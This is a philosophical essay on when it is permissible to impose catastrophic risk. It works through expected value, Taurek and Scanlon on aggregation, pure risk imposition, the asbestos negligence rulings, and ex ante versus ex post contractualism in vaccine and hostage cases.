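# The duty not to impose catastrophic risk, and when it conflicts with expected value

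## Expected value, aggregation and duties owed to each person

To impose a risk on someone is to act in a way that raises their chance of being harmed. People do this constantly. A driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian dies, and a factory that vents a chemical does the same to its neighbours. A catastrophic risk is a chance of an event that would kill a very large number of people or, in the extreme case, everyone alive. A few acts, such as testing a new kind of weapon, may impose catastrophic risks.

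Philosophers disagree about when someone may impose a catastrophic risk. One view is that it is permissible if the expected benefits, summed over everyone, exceed the expected harms. Another is that whoever imposes the risk owes a justification to each person exposed to it, and that a large total benefit to other people may not provide one.

### The expected-value rule

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula, here with V for value where the entry has U for utility:

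$$EV(A)=\sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,V(o)$$

O is the set of possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and V(o) is how good that outcome is. In the entry's example, a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

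Only one person's interests are at stake there. As a rule of ethics, the expected-value rule is that one should choose the available act with the highest expected value, summed over all people. Because the order of summing makes no difference, the total is just everyone's individual prospects added together:

$$EV(A)=\sum_i EV_i(A)$$

The calculation ignores everything else about the people, including who runs the risk and who gets the benefit. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion. Or they can vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom then has a 0.001 chance of dying. Sending in the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and venting the gas leads to 10, so under the rule the managers should send him in.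 Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to do so, because it is unfair to the repairman.

The usual defence of maximising expected value appeals to the long run. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, then about 100 more people a year will die under the laxer law, because chance evens out over so many accidents. Chance does not even out over one-off events, so this defence is weakest for catastrophic risks. Hansson gives the example of nuclear war, whose effects would be too large to average out even if every human decision maximised expected value. Decision theorists also appeal to representation theorems, which derive expected-utility maximisation from conditions on rational preference and do not depend on the long run. But those theorems concern the consistency of one agent's preferences, and leave open whether that agent should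 rank outcomes by adding up what happens to different people.

### Whether the numbers count

That adding up is called aggregation, and it allows many small gains to outweigh one large loss. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued against it using a case where it seems most plausible. Someone has a supply of a drug, and six people will die without it. One of them needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people think the five should get the drug because they think five deaths are worse than one.

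Suppose David owns a drug that could save either him or five other people. If someone urged him to give it up because five deaths would be worse than one, Taurek would ask for whom they would be worse. They would not be worse for David. Each of the five would lose his own life, and that loss is no greater because four others die too. Nobody suffers a loss five times the size, just as many people's headaches do not add up to a migraine for any of them. If Taurek had no tie to any of the six, he would toss a coin to give each person an even chance. He would do the same if there were fifty people on one side instead of five.

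The argument moves from what David may do for himself to what a stranger may do for David, and that step is questionable. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, restated it with a choice between saving one stranger's life and another's arm. If the second stranger may save his own arm, and if everyone else ought to do whatever he ought to do, then a bystander has no duty to save the life. Taurek accepted that result. It is very hard to believe, and the mistake is probably the assumption that the bystander has the same duties as the arm's owner. A person can plausibly give his own body more weight than other people have to give it.

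A further objection, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), is that if numbers never count, nobody has a reason not to steer a runaway trolley away from one worker and into five. Few deontologists (philosophers who hold that some acts are wrong however much good they do) accept Taurek's whole view, but many keep his starting point, that every loss is some particular person's loss.

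### Justifying an act to each person

T. M. Scanlon built a theory on a similar thought in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). His view, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by principles that no one could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains how to test a principle that would permit the act. Each person may object to the burden the principle would place on them, and this objection is their complaint. It is then compared with the complaints other people would have against the alternatives. A person cannot reasonably reject the principle if every alternative would burden someone else more heavily. People may not combine their complaints into a larger one.

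Scanlon's best-known illustration, quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006), concerns Jones, a man whose arm is under fallen electrical equipment in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks, though the injury will not get worse with time. Freeing him means cutting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match will not be over for an hour. Scanlon holds that the rescuers should free him at once. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* explains that each viewer's complaint is about missing some football, whereas Jones's is about continuing agony. A million more viewers would add a million more complaints, none stronger than the rest. The expected-value rule would leave Jones where he is if the audience were large enough.

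Bertram doubted that the verdict matches convictions people commonly hold. Even if he is right, that tells against the example more than the theory.

Cases where the complaints are equal, or nearly so, are a more serious problem for one-by-one comparison. If five swimmers are drowning on one rock and one on another, every complaint is the same, and strict one-by-one comparison seems to lead to Taurek's coin toss. Scanlon lets numbers break ties, because one of the five can object that a coin toss treats the case as though that swimmer were not there. But there is no tie if the choice is between one person's agony for a hundred years and a million people's agony for a hundred years less a day. The single person has the largest complaint, by one day, and it is hard to accept that this settles the matter. Scanlon later remarked that he had been "under no illusion" that he had solved the problem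 of aggregation, and Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, still counts it among the most vexing problems that such theories face. Some contractualists therefore accept limited aggregation, which permits summing claims only when each is serious enough compared with the strongest claim against it.

### How strict the duty is

If people do owe each other duties of this kind, the next question is whether those duties still bind when the stakes are enormous. An absolute duty binds whatever the consequences. Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", is the usual example of someone who holds this view. An overridable duty gives way when enough is at stake. In the version called threshold deontology, it may be wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives but permissible to save a thousand. Defenders of this view have trouble explaining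 why the threshold is a thousand and not nine hundred. They also have to let some aggregation back in, because they must add up what is at stake to tell whether it reaches the threshold.

In that debate, the reason to break the duty is normally to prevent a catastrophe, as when a bomb will go off unless someone tortures the prisoner. Keeping a duty not to impose catastrophic risk, however, protects people from catastrophe. A large benefit might override this duty, or a second catastrophe that the risky act would help to prevent.

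A duty not to endanger people also differs from a duty to rescue them. Taurek's drug and Jones's accident are both cases about whom to help, and the person choosing did not create the danger. Holding a baby's head under water is a killing, while many deontologists think that walking past a baby who lies face down in a puddle, though dreadful, is a failure to save and violates a different and weaker duty. Scanlon explicitly limits his principle of rescue, which requires us to prevent something very bad when doing so takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. The duty not to kill normally holds even when keeping it takes a large sacrifice.

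### An example with 8 billion people

Suppose a company can deploy a new technology across the world. Of the 8 billion people alive, 7 billion would use it, and each user would gain 2 days of life. The other 1 billion would gain nothing. Deployment would also expose all 8 billion to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and each of them has 40 years left to live.

Forty years is 14,610 days, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing them costs each person 1.46 days in expectation.

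| | People | Gain each (days) | Expected loss each (days) | Net each (days) | Group total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 7 billion | 2 | 1.46 | +0.54 | +3.77 billion |
| Non-users | 1 billion | 0 | 1.46 | −1.46 | −1.46 billion |
| Everyone | 8 billion | | | | +2.31 billion |

The expected-value rule permits the deployment, and requires it if the only alternative is to do nothing, because 2.31 billion days, or about 6.3 million years of life, is better than zero. The verdict would be the same for any number of users above roughly 5.8 billion.

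A one-by-one comparison uses the same individual figures without adding them up. Rethink Priorities measures the strength of a person's claim largely by the difference the act makes to that person's own expected value. This is an ex ante approach, which judges complaints by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, whereas an ex post approach judges them by the harms people end up suffering. A non-user's complaint against deployment is then worth 1.46 days, and a user's complaint against a ban is worth 0.54 days. Since nobody on either side has a larger complaint than a non-user's, non-users can reasonably reject a principle that permits the deployment, and the deployment is impermissible on this comparison. The result would be the same with only one non-user, because the sizes of the two groups don't affect it.

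This does not give the non-users a veto. If the technology gave its users 3 days each, every user would lose 1.54 days in expectation under a ban, and a user would have the strongest complaint. Hansson considers a rule that would give each person a veto, under which nobody may be exposed to a risk unless a benefit to that same person outweighs it. He rejects it because it would stop all car traffic and almost every other technology. He tentatively proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

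Contractualists give a similar reply about Jeb, an Amish farmer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry. Jeb lives under a flight path, wants nothing from air travel, and dies when debris falls on him. They argue that although Jeb gains nothing from flying, he does gain from living among people who are free to pursue their own ways of life, some of which put others at small risk. This reply probably does not cover the billion non-users, who would face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death from a single decision and impose no comparable risk on anyone else.

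The distinction between endangering and failing to help also favours the non-users, because deployment would endanger them, whereas a ban would only withhold a gain from the users. But the users' 0.54 days is more than a third of the non-users' 1.46. Someone who accepts limited aggregation might judge the two close enough for the claims to be summed, and the users' claims would then prevail. The 2.31 billion days might also be enough to override the duty, if it can be overridden. The prohibition is secure only if claims this far apart may not be summed and a total of that size does not override the duty.

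All these figures count only people now alive. They are the same whether the risks to different people are independent, in which case about 800,000 people would die, or everyone would die together, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of that happening.

The harder cases, imagined and real, turn on three questions:

1. Does imposing a catastrophic risk wrong people even if nothing goes wrong? If the danger is a single event that kills everyone or no one, then in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the non-users lose nothing at all.
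2. Can a duty against imposing such a risk forbid an act or deployment that expected value favours, once the benefits include lives saved as well as days added?
3. Who bears the duty when many actors create the risk together, and no one of them could remove it by holding back?

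## A game of Russian roulette in which nobody is hurt

Someone slips into a sleeping stranger's room with a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet, spins the cylinder, aims at the stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty. The intruder leaves and never does it again, and the stranger never finds out.

Nearly everyone thinks the player did something seriously wrong, but it is hard to say what, because the stranger wakes up exactly as well off as if the player had stayed at home. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed risks of this sort in her essay *Imposing Risks*, in her collection *Rights, Restitution, and Risk* (1986). Philosophers call the player's act a pure risk imposition because it raises someone's chance of harm but the harm doesn't happen. A gamble with everyone's lives that happens to harm no one is also a pure risk imposition.

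Under the expected-value rule, the game is wrong because a one-in-six chance of killing the stranger outweighs a moment's excitement, but a large enough thrill, or enough paying spectators, would make it permissible. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, argues that no amount of pleasure could, that a bystander may use force to stop the player, and that the state may punish the player afterwards. Permissible force and punishment are the usual signs that an act infringes someone's rights, but it is hard to say which right the player infringes when the stranger has lost nothing.

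### Is the risk itself a harm?

The simplest answer is that the player did harm the stranger, who just didn't notice. Claire Finkelstein defended this view in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003). She argues that people are worse off when the world is not as they prefer, and that people prefer not to be at risk. If a pilot neglects to repair an engine and the plane lands safely, the passengers were still worse off during the flight, because they would have preferred a sound plane.

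People mostly want to avoid risk because they want to avoid injury. Someone who wants snow only so that he can ski gains nothing from a snowfall if he stays at home. Similarly, it is hard to see how frustrating the stranger's wish to be safe makes him worse off if he is never injured. It is also wrong to endanger a baby, even though it has no preferences about revolvers, and to endanger a thrill-seeker, at least without asking, even though he might enjoy flying in a faulty plane.

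Counting risk as a harm also creates a problem of arithmetic. Suppose one person faces a 50% risk of an electric shock and another a 25% risk of the same shock, and both get it. If the shock is a harm of 100 units, and each risk is a harm of 100 multiplied by its probability, then the first person has suffered 150 units and the second 125, although the same thing happened to both. Finkelstein replies that the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so each total is 100. Placani (2016), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, accepts this and compares the risk to a seed, which becomes part of the plant that grows from it. But if the first person had already suffered 50 units and the second 25, the shock itself adds only 50 for the first and 75 for the second, which is no easier to believe than the unequal totals.

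Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, attacks the idea differently, by asking what a risk is. A risk might be a degree of belief. Rowe imagines a woman who aims a revolver at a man on a park bench, believing that she has loaded one live round when in fact she has loaded a blank. She thinks he has a 1 in 6 chance of dying, but he has none. Rowe argues that her belief can't set back the man's interests, because it exists only in her head.

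A risk might instead be a feature of the world, independent of anyone's beliefs. In Rowe's second case, the woman connects a gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls, so that the gun will fire if ball 13 comes out. Suppose a perfect predictor works out that ball 13 will not come out. A guardian of the man's interests who knew this would have no reason to switch the machine off, but would have one if the tumbling of the balls were itself a harm to him.

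In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson replies that an objective probability is the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows every relevant knowable fact. Facts about the world determine this probability, much as they determine the temperature, and it can set back someone's interest in safety even if nobody is aware of it. In the lottery machine case, if a perfect prediction is possible, the probability of ball 13 was zero, so the man was never at risk and the case does not support the objection.

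This answers Rowe, but it has a very counterintuitive result. Once the revolver's cylinder has stopped, anybody who opened it could see where the bullet is. So by Stefánsson's measure, the stranger faced no risk when the player pulled the trigger, and at most a brief one while the cylinder was spinning. Most people would say that pulling the trigger was the worst part. The preference view still has defenders, including Zhou, who argues for it in *Undesirably risky affairs* but concedes that it is widely unpopular.

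Risks sometimes harm people through their effects. If a pedestrian sees a car swerving towards her, jumps clear and spends the night shaking, the driver has harmed her. Even then, the risk itself may not have caused the harm. If the real chance of a collision was one in a thousand and she thought it was one in two, much of her fear came from her mistake. A blindfolded pedestrian who never notices the car suffers no fear, but the driver wrongs her just as much. Harm therefore explains the wrong in only a narrow range of cases, which doesn't include the case of the sleeping stranger.

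### Closing off safe options

John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), argues that risks harm people by limiting their autonomy. He takes from Joseph Raz the idea that people direct their own lives only if they have an adequate range of acceptable options. Someone who sets a trap on a path removes other people's option of walking there safely, even if they never go that way. Oberdiek thinks imposing a risk also removes safe options. If a bullet passes just beside your head, one step to the left would have killed you, so for that moment you were not free to take that step.

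Placani finds this an odd description of an attempted murder. The victim would complain that somebody tried to kill him, and losing the chance to step left would hardly matter to him. Placani also points out that it would be wrong to fire at someone in a coma, who has no options to lose. The stranger, too, was asleep and not about to make any choice. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that talk of risk "limiting" options is metaphorical, since some wrongdoers leave their victims with as many choices as before.

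Oberdiek's account also has difficulty with degrees of risk. It treats the possibility of harm as what matters, however likely the harm is, so a trap that works half the time would restrict a person exactly as much as one that works one time in 200.

In any case, a danger to the whole planet is not much like a trap, because nobody can avoid it. It affects every option equally, so it gives no one a reason to choose differently. Oberdiek could reply that this is the worst possible loss of autonomy, since no safe option is left, but no option in ordinary life is perfectly safe either.

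### Being treated as a target

Placani argues that the wrong lies in disrespect. Someone who tries to harm people without their consent treats them as targets and denies that they are anyone's moral equal. In one example, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, meaning to kill her, and a passing car blocks the shot. The car does not lessen the wrong to the mother. The account covers people who are asleep or in a coma. Placani also holds that the daughter harmed her mother, because everyone has an interest in their dignity and the daughter set back that interest.

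Rowe's case of the blank cartridge makes that last step harder to defend. The woman shows the man on the bench just as much contempt whether the round is live or blank. If the contempt is what harms him, then the risk doesn't, because when the round is blank the risk exists only in her mind. But he can still complain that she wronged him.

A second difficulty is that Placani's argument mainly concerns people who intend harm. The roulette player may want only the thrill and hope that the chamber is empty. Placani allows that reckless acts can offend dignity too, but does not work out which ones. An example from Smith suggests that intentions matter less than Placani's focus implies. A man whose toaster is broken is offered a slice of toast if he will play roulette on his neighbour. The revolver is picked at random from a huge pile in which only one has a bullet. The man wants only the toast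 and has no wish to endanger anybody, but his behaviour is hardly better than that of someone who plays for the sake of the danger.

Rahul Kumar's version of the idea avoids both problems. As Rowe summarises it, one person wrongs another by failing to treat them as someone who is owed a justification, even if the first person neither intends nor causes harm. The man who wants toast has no justification he could give his neighbour for pulling the trigger, and he acts as if he doesn't owe one.

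This seems to be the best available explanation, but it is incomplete. Firing at people is disrespectful because there is already a duty not to do it, so disrespect can't be the source of the duty. Kumar needs a separate test of which risks are justifiable to the people who bear them, and contractualists disagree about what that test should be. The lack of an agreed test hardly matters in the bedroom, where no serious test would excuse the player, but it matters a great deal for catastrophic risks. The people who impose those risks may have thought carefully about everyone's good and show contempt for nobody. If they wrong the people who stand to gain nothing, it is because they can't adequately justify the risk to those people.

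### A right against harm and nothing more

A sceptic would say that the stranger has no complaint. On this view, the only criticisms of the player are that they have a vicious character and might have killed someone.

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, provides part of the basis for this position. She holds that we have claims against others that they not cause us harm, and that people can infringe those claims without being at fault. In her example, a man comes home at nine, as he always does, and flips the light switch in his hall. An unpredictable series of coincidences then sends a flash of electricity into the house next door, badly burning his neighbour. Thomson thinks the man infringed his neighbour's claim and, given the actual facts, ought not to have flipped the switch, even though he could not have known this.

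If what actually happens determines whether a claim is infringed, the roulette player's case is the reverse of the light-switch case, because the player is badly at fault but infringes no claim against harm. For any claim to have been infringed, the stranger would need a separate right not to be put at risk, and Thomson doubted that there is one.

Stephen Perry partly agrees with the sceptic. He denies that a risk can be a harm, but allows that imposing one might still be a wrong. As Placani explains his reasoning, our interest in not being in danger derives from our interest in not suffering injury, and only setbacks to basic interests, such as the interest in avoiding injury, are harms. Heidi Hurd has argued that even calling the imposition of risk a wrong is circular, because to risk is to risk a wrong, so the risking can't be what the wrong consists in. Placani answers that endangering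 someone is one wrong and the injury that may follow is another, and that the first need not be defined in terms of itself.

The sceptic can explain some of the signs of a rights infringement. A bystander may tackle the player because the bystander doesn't know where the bullet is. Someone who had looked and knew the chamber was empty would have less reason to break the player's arm.

The sceptic can't provide a duty that anyone could follow. People deciding whether to pull a trigger don't know how it will turn out, and under a rule against harming, they will have broken the rule only if they are unlucky. This defect is worst when everyone's lives are at stake, because people who took the gamble and won would have infringed nobody's rights, and if they lost, nobody would be left to complain. To protect people against catastrophic risk, a right has to apply when the decision is made, based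 on the evidence available then, which in the player's case was that the stranger had a 1 in 6 chance of dying for no benefit.

### The problem of paralysis

If the stranger has a right not to be endangered, presumably so does everyone else, and almost anything a person does endangers somebody. In Smith's example, making toast has some chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills the man next door. Driving is far more dangerous. If every risk infringes a right, and infringing a right is always wrong, then nobody may drive or make toast. This is called the problem of paralysis.

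One response is that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Smith raises two objections. For the first, suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. The player picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which is loaded, with one bullet in its six chambers. The stranger's chance of dying is then 1 in 600,000, so the threshold would allow the game, even though it is just as outrageous as before.

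The other objection uses an example from David McCarthy. A landowner has to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond that he shares with one neighbour, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harmful exposure. If he tips it into a river, each of the million people downstream has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. When those risks are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is

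$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.63$$

A threshold between the two individual risks would forbid the pond and permit the river, though the river is far more likely to hurt someone.

McCarthy concludes that imposing any risk on someone, however slight, infringes a right, but that infringing a right is often permissible. Someone who suddenly falls ill may take a life-saving dose from another person's stockpile if there is no time to ask. Driving would likewise be permissible, because the reasons for it are good enough. Smith objects that this makes rights very weak, since people make toast only because they like it, and that would be enough to override a neighbour's right not to be put at risk.

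Considering the kind of risk an act involves, as well as its size, seems more promising. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder asks how general rules would affect people. Permitting everyone to impose certain risks would damage the well-being of those exposed, while forbidding certain others would severely restrict everyone's freedom to act. Roulette plainly belongs to the first group and making toast to the second. Smith proposes to judge risks by how abnormal the harm would be as well as by how probable it is. A toaster would kill the man next door only if something went wrong, whereas a revolver with a bullet in it can fire without anything going wrong, however many empty revolvers were in the pile it came from.

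Reciprocity, the idea behind Hansson's equitable system of risk-taking, explains why people may drive better than it explains why they may make toast. Motorists endanger one another, but they all get to use the roads, and even someone who never drives relies on ambulances and deliveries. The roulette player puts the stranger at risk without including them in any such exchange of risks and benefits.

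The remaining proposal is that people may impose risks as long as they pay for them. It draws on McCarthy's argument that people can owe compensation for imposing a risk even when no harm follows. Holm, in *A Right against Risk-Imposition*, argues that both thresholds and compensation run into serious problems. One problem with payment is that a player who leaves a thousand pounds on the bedside table has still wronged the stranger.

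### Catastrophic risks with one-sided benefits

These proposals do much worse when a single event could kill very many people and only some of those at risk could benefit. Suppose the chemical in the river will harm either all million people downstream or none of them.

| | People exposed | Chance for each person | Chance that anyone is harmed | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
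| River, independent risks | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | About 63% | 1 |
| River, all or none | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |

A threshold for individual risk treats the two rivers alike. It would also exempt a 1 in 1,000,000 risk as trivial, whether that risk fell on one person or on everyone on Earth. Its defenders could lower the threshold as the number of possible deaths rises, but then the individual's right would depend on how many others are in danger, which is a form of aggregation.

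McCarthy's overridable rights apply to catastrophic risks, but they tell us very little about when such a risk may be imposed, because that depends on which benefits may be weighed against the right. If all benefits to everyone count and may be added up, the result will be close to the expected-value rule.

Reciprocity holds up best because it permits driving but not gambles in which some people take the benefits and others only share the danger, like the billion non-users in the earlier example of a technology deployed across the world. But it rules out only unfair gambles, so it would allow even a risk to humanity's survival if everyone shared the risk and gained enough from it.

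Nobody can be compensated after a catastrophe that kills everyone, but compensation in advance is conceivable. In the earlier example, the users gain more than the non-users lose. Days of life cannot be transferred, but the users could pay the non-users enough money to make up for their loss and still gain overall, so nobody would lose on balance. This would meet the reciprocity condition by making the benefits mutual. The users would have to actually make these payments, since gaining enough to cover them is not sufficient, and the money would have to reach a billion people before the deployment. Some of those people might refuse to be put at risk at any price.

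### Asbestos and the law of negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove damage as well as carelessness, so English courts have had to decide whether a raised risk of disease is itself damage. In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co Ltd*, heard with several similar claims, employers had negligently exposed their workers to asbestos. The workers developed pleural plaques, which Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Ltd* describes as a fibrous thickening of the pleural membrane around the lungs. Plaques rarely cause symptoms, but they show that the lungs contain asbestos fibres, which can cause fatal diseases.

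For 20 years people with plaques had been able to get compensation, of up to £15,000 according to New Law Journal's *Pleural plaques case goes to House of Lords* (2007), until the Court of Appeal ended this in January 2006. Law Gazette's *Issue of principle* quotes Lord Phillips's remark that a risk one person makes light of may "blight the life of another". Lady Justice Smith dissented, thinking most reasonable people would expect these workers to receive something, and that this expectation should outweigh the policy arguments against compensating them.

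The House of Lords unanimously upheld the majority's decision on 17 October 2007. Litigation Letter's *Pleural plaques* reports that the judges held that symptomless plaques are not damage, and neither is the risk of future illness or anxiety about it. The workers also could not use the plaques to claim for the risk, because asbestos caused both and the plaques did not cause the risk.

One claimant, Mr Grieves, had become mentally ill from worrying about what might happen to him, but he lost too. According to Thompsons' *House of Lords rejects pleural plaques claim*, the judges held that such a risk would not make a person of reasonable fortitude ill.

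The ruling is consistent with Perry and Rowe's views on harm. The employers had been negligent, and the workers lost only because the law also requires damage, so the ruling does not imply that the employers did nothing wrong. The sleeping stranger would have an even weaker claim, because the workers at least had a physical change in their bodies and, in one case, a psychiatric illness.

Criminal law, unlike the law of negligence, punishes dangerous driving even when no one is hurt. Only rules of this kind could help with a risk to everyone's life, because a negligence claim arises after the damage, when there would be no claimants and no court.

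## Choosing a vaccine that will fail some children

A virus is about to kill a million young children, and the authorities can produce only one of two vaccines in time. The safe vaccine would save every child but permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. The risky vaccine would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying because the vaccine had no effect. Its failures would be independent from child to child.

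Johann Frick introduced this case, Mass Vaccination, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Unlike the roulette player, the authorities want only to help, and either vaccine is much better for every child than no vaccine. But contractualists can assess the risky vaccine ex ante, by each child's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by what happens to the children, and the two methods lead to opposite choices.

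With the risky vaccine, the expected number of deaths is 1,000. Nobody could name the victims in advance, but the probability that there would be at least one is

$$1-0.999^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-3\times10^{-435}$$

### Prospects and outcomes

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) values a child's life at 10 in full health, 8 with a paralysed leg and 0 if the child dies. The safe vaccine is then worth 8 to each child, and the risky one 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99. Ex ante, every child has a complaint of 1.99 against the safe vaccine and none against the risky one. The expected-value rule also favours the risky vaccine, because it adds up a million identical prospects.

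Ex post, the strongest complaints come from the children for whom the risky vaccine fails. Each loses the life worth 8 that they would have had with the safe vaccine. A child who gets the safe vaccine loses at most 2. Contractualists do not add up the million smaller losses, so on this comparison the authorities should choose the safe vaccine.

The two methods allow very different failure rates. Ex ante, the risky vaccine would remain the better choice until its failure rate reached 20%, or 200,000 expected deaths. Ex post, the authorities would have to reject it even if it failed only 1 child in 100,000, because at least one death among a million children would still be almost certain.

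Scanlon originally judged principles ex post. He has since changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's article, but many contractualists have not followed him. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, still describes a debate between two camps.

### The argument from a single child

Frick's main argument starts with one infected child, whom Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, calls Clara. Anyone who cared only about Clara would give her the risky vaccine. If there is a second child in the same position, and enough vaccine for both, that is no reason to change the choice for Clara, and the same reasoning applies to the second child. Adding more children, even a million, never creates a conflict between them. Whatever happens, the authorities can tell each child that they did what was best for that child given what they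 knew. They could not say this if they chose the safe vaccine.

The argument supports ex ante Pareto. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) defines this as the principle that people should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected utility than any other option does.

If the vaccine fails Clara, she has no complaint about the choice. Ex post contractualists have to explain why a child who faced the same odds in the mass programme and died does have one. They usually answer that in the mass programme someone was certain to die. Frick objects that this strengthens one child's complaint by appealing to what would have happened to other children, which he regards as aggregation across possible outcomes.

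The ex post method also seems to forbid too much. Endörfer supposes that ten million people are in the same position as Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path, each with a one in a million chance of serious injury. Some of them will foreseeably be maimed, and being maimed is much worse than going without aeroplanes, so under the ex post method nobody may fly. Aaron James, who defends the ex ante method, objects that under the ex post method "complaints of death will always carry the day".

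Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, adds an odder problem. A pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical that has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing each resident, independently of the others. The chance of at least one death is about 63% across the state's 40 million people, but just over 1% among the 450,000 people in Santa Barbara County. Ex post contractualists might therefore have to forbid the state government to release the chemical, while permitting every small county to release it. Every resident faces the same danger either way, so it is hard to say whom the state would have wronged.

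### What ignorance can justify

An example by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, which Suikkanen discusses, shows the case for judging ex post most clearly. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. The only villager who can operate the mine detector is unwell and will catch pneumonia by going out. The injury from the mine would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. If the pneumonia counts as a loss of 1, each labourer's 1% chance of a loss of 10 is an expected loss of 0.1. Judged ex ante, the villager may stay in bed, because no labourer's expected loss is as large as the villager's certain loss of 1. Most people would find that verdict shocking. The expected-value rule avoids it by comparing the villager's loss with the labourers' combined expected loss, which is 10.

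Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve develop an argument from this unease. Two children, Adam and Bill, are going blind, and a stranger, Teresa, can treat both with one of two medicines. The first leaves both with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 to each. The second gives one child perfect sight, worth 1, and leaves the other severely impaired, at 0.65. Each child has an even chance of either outcome, so the second medicine is worth 0.825 to each in expectation and is better by ex ante Pareto.

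But if Teresa knew that Bill would be the unlucky one, she would choose the equal medicine, because sparing Bill the severe impairment matters more than giving Adam perfect sight. If she knew that Adam would be unlucky, she would choose the same medicine for his sake. She therefore knows that she would choose it with full information, whoever turned out to be unlucky, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it would be irrational not to choose it now.

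Applied to the vaccines, the argument is that someone with full information would have a list of about 1,000 names and would choose the safe vaccine to save those children. The list could be empty, but the probability of that is negligible. The argument works only for people who would make that choice. Someone who accepts aggregation would still choose the risky vaccine after seeing the names, because a million working legs are worth more in total on Rüger's scale.

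Frick can't reply in that way, because he accepts that knowing who the children are would matter. He imagines another vaccine that is sure to fail 1,000 identified children who carry a particular gene, and he thinks the authorities should choose the safe vaccine instead. But he thinks they may use the vaccine that fails these children if identifying them would cost too much.

Rüger presses on this point with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. Twenty-five boxes are made of extra-heavy glass and one of regular glass. Someone has to tell the villain where to shoot. If he shoots at the regular box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, the glass will stop the bullets, but splinters will disfigure the hostages, leaving each at 9.5 instead of 10. When everyone can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the regular box, contractualists would spare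 her.

If the glass boxes are painted opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the regular box. Shooting at the 25 heavy boxes gives each hostage an expected value of 9.52, while shooting at the regular box gives each 9.62, so the ex ante method now favours killing the person inside it. Rüger can't see how painting the glass could make that difference. The result also depends on how many people are in the heavy boxes: with fewer than 20, the method would spare the person in the regular box, although each person's injury would be the same.

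Defenders of the ex ante method can accept this verdict, since every hostage would want the villain to shoot at the regular box. But they must then admit that their method sometimes means sacrificing one person's life to spare many others a fairly minor injury, which contractualists set out to avoid.

### Doomed victims and luckless victims

In Rüger's case the victim is already in the box before anyone chooses. For Steuwer, this matters a great deal. Steuwer builds on a sequence of cases by Michael Otsuka in which a comet is bringing a deadly pathogen and the government has two ways to contain it. One would cost Bob Johnson, a Florida man, his leg. The other would endanger 40 million Californians, in one of these ways:

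- **Dust:** a dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic condition. Nobody knows who that is.
- **Wheel:** a giant roulette wheel in the sky will pick one Californian at random and kill them.
- **Guns:** a separate gun points at each Californian, and each gun has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing.

Otsuka thinks Bob should lose his leg in both Dust and Wheel. On Frick's version of the ex ante method, each Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying in each of the three cases, so Bob should keep his leg in all of them.

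Steuwer takes a position between them. In Dust, the cloud is certain to kill a particular person, and Steuwer gives that person's complaint full weight even though nobody knows who they are. In Wheel, nobody faces more than a tiny chance of death until the wheel spins, so the government may endanger the Californians. Steuwer calls the victim in Dust doomed and the victim in Wheel luckless.

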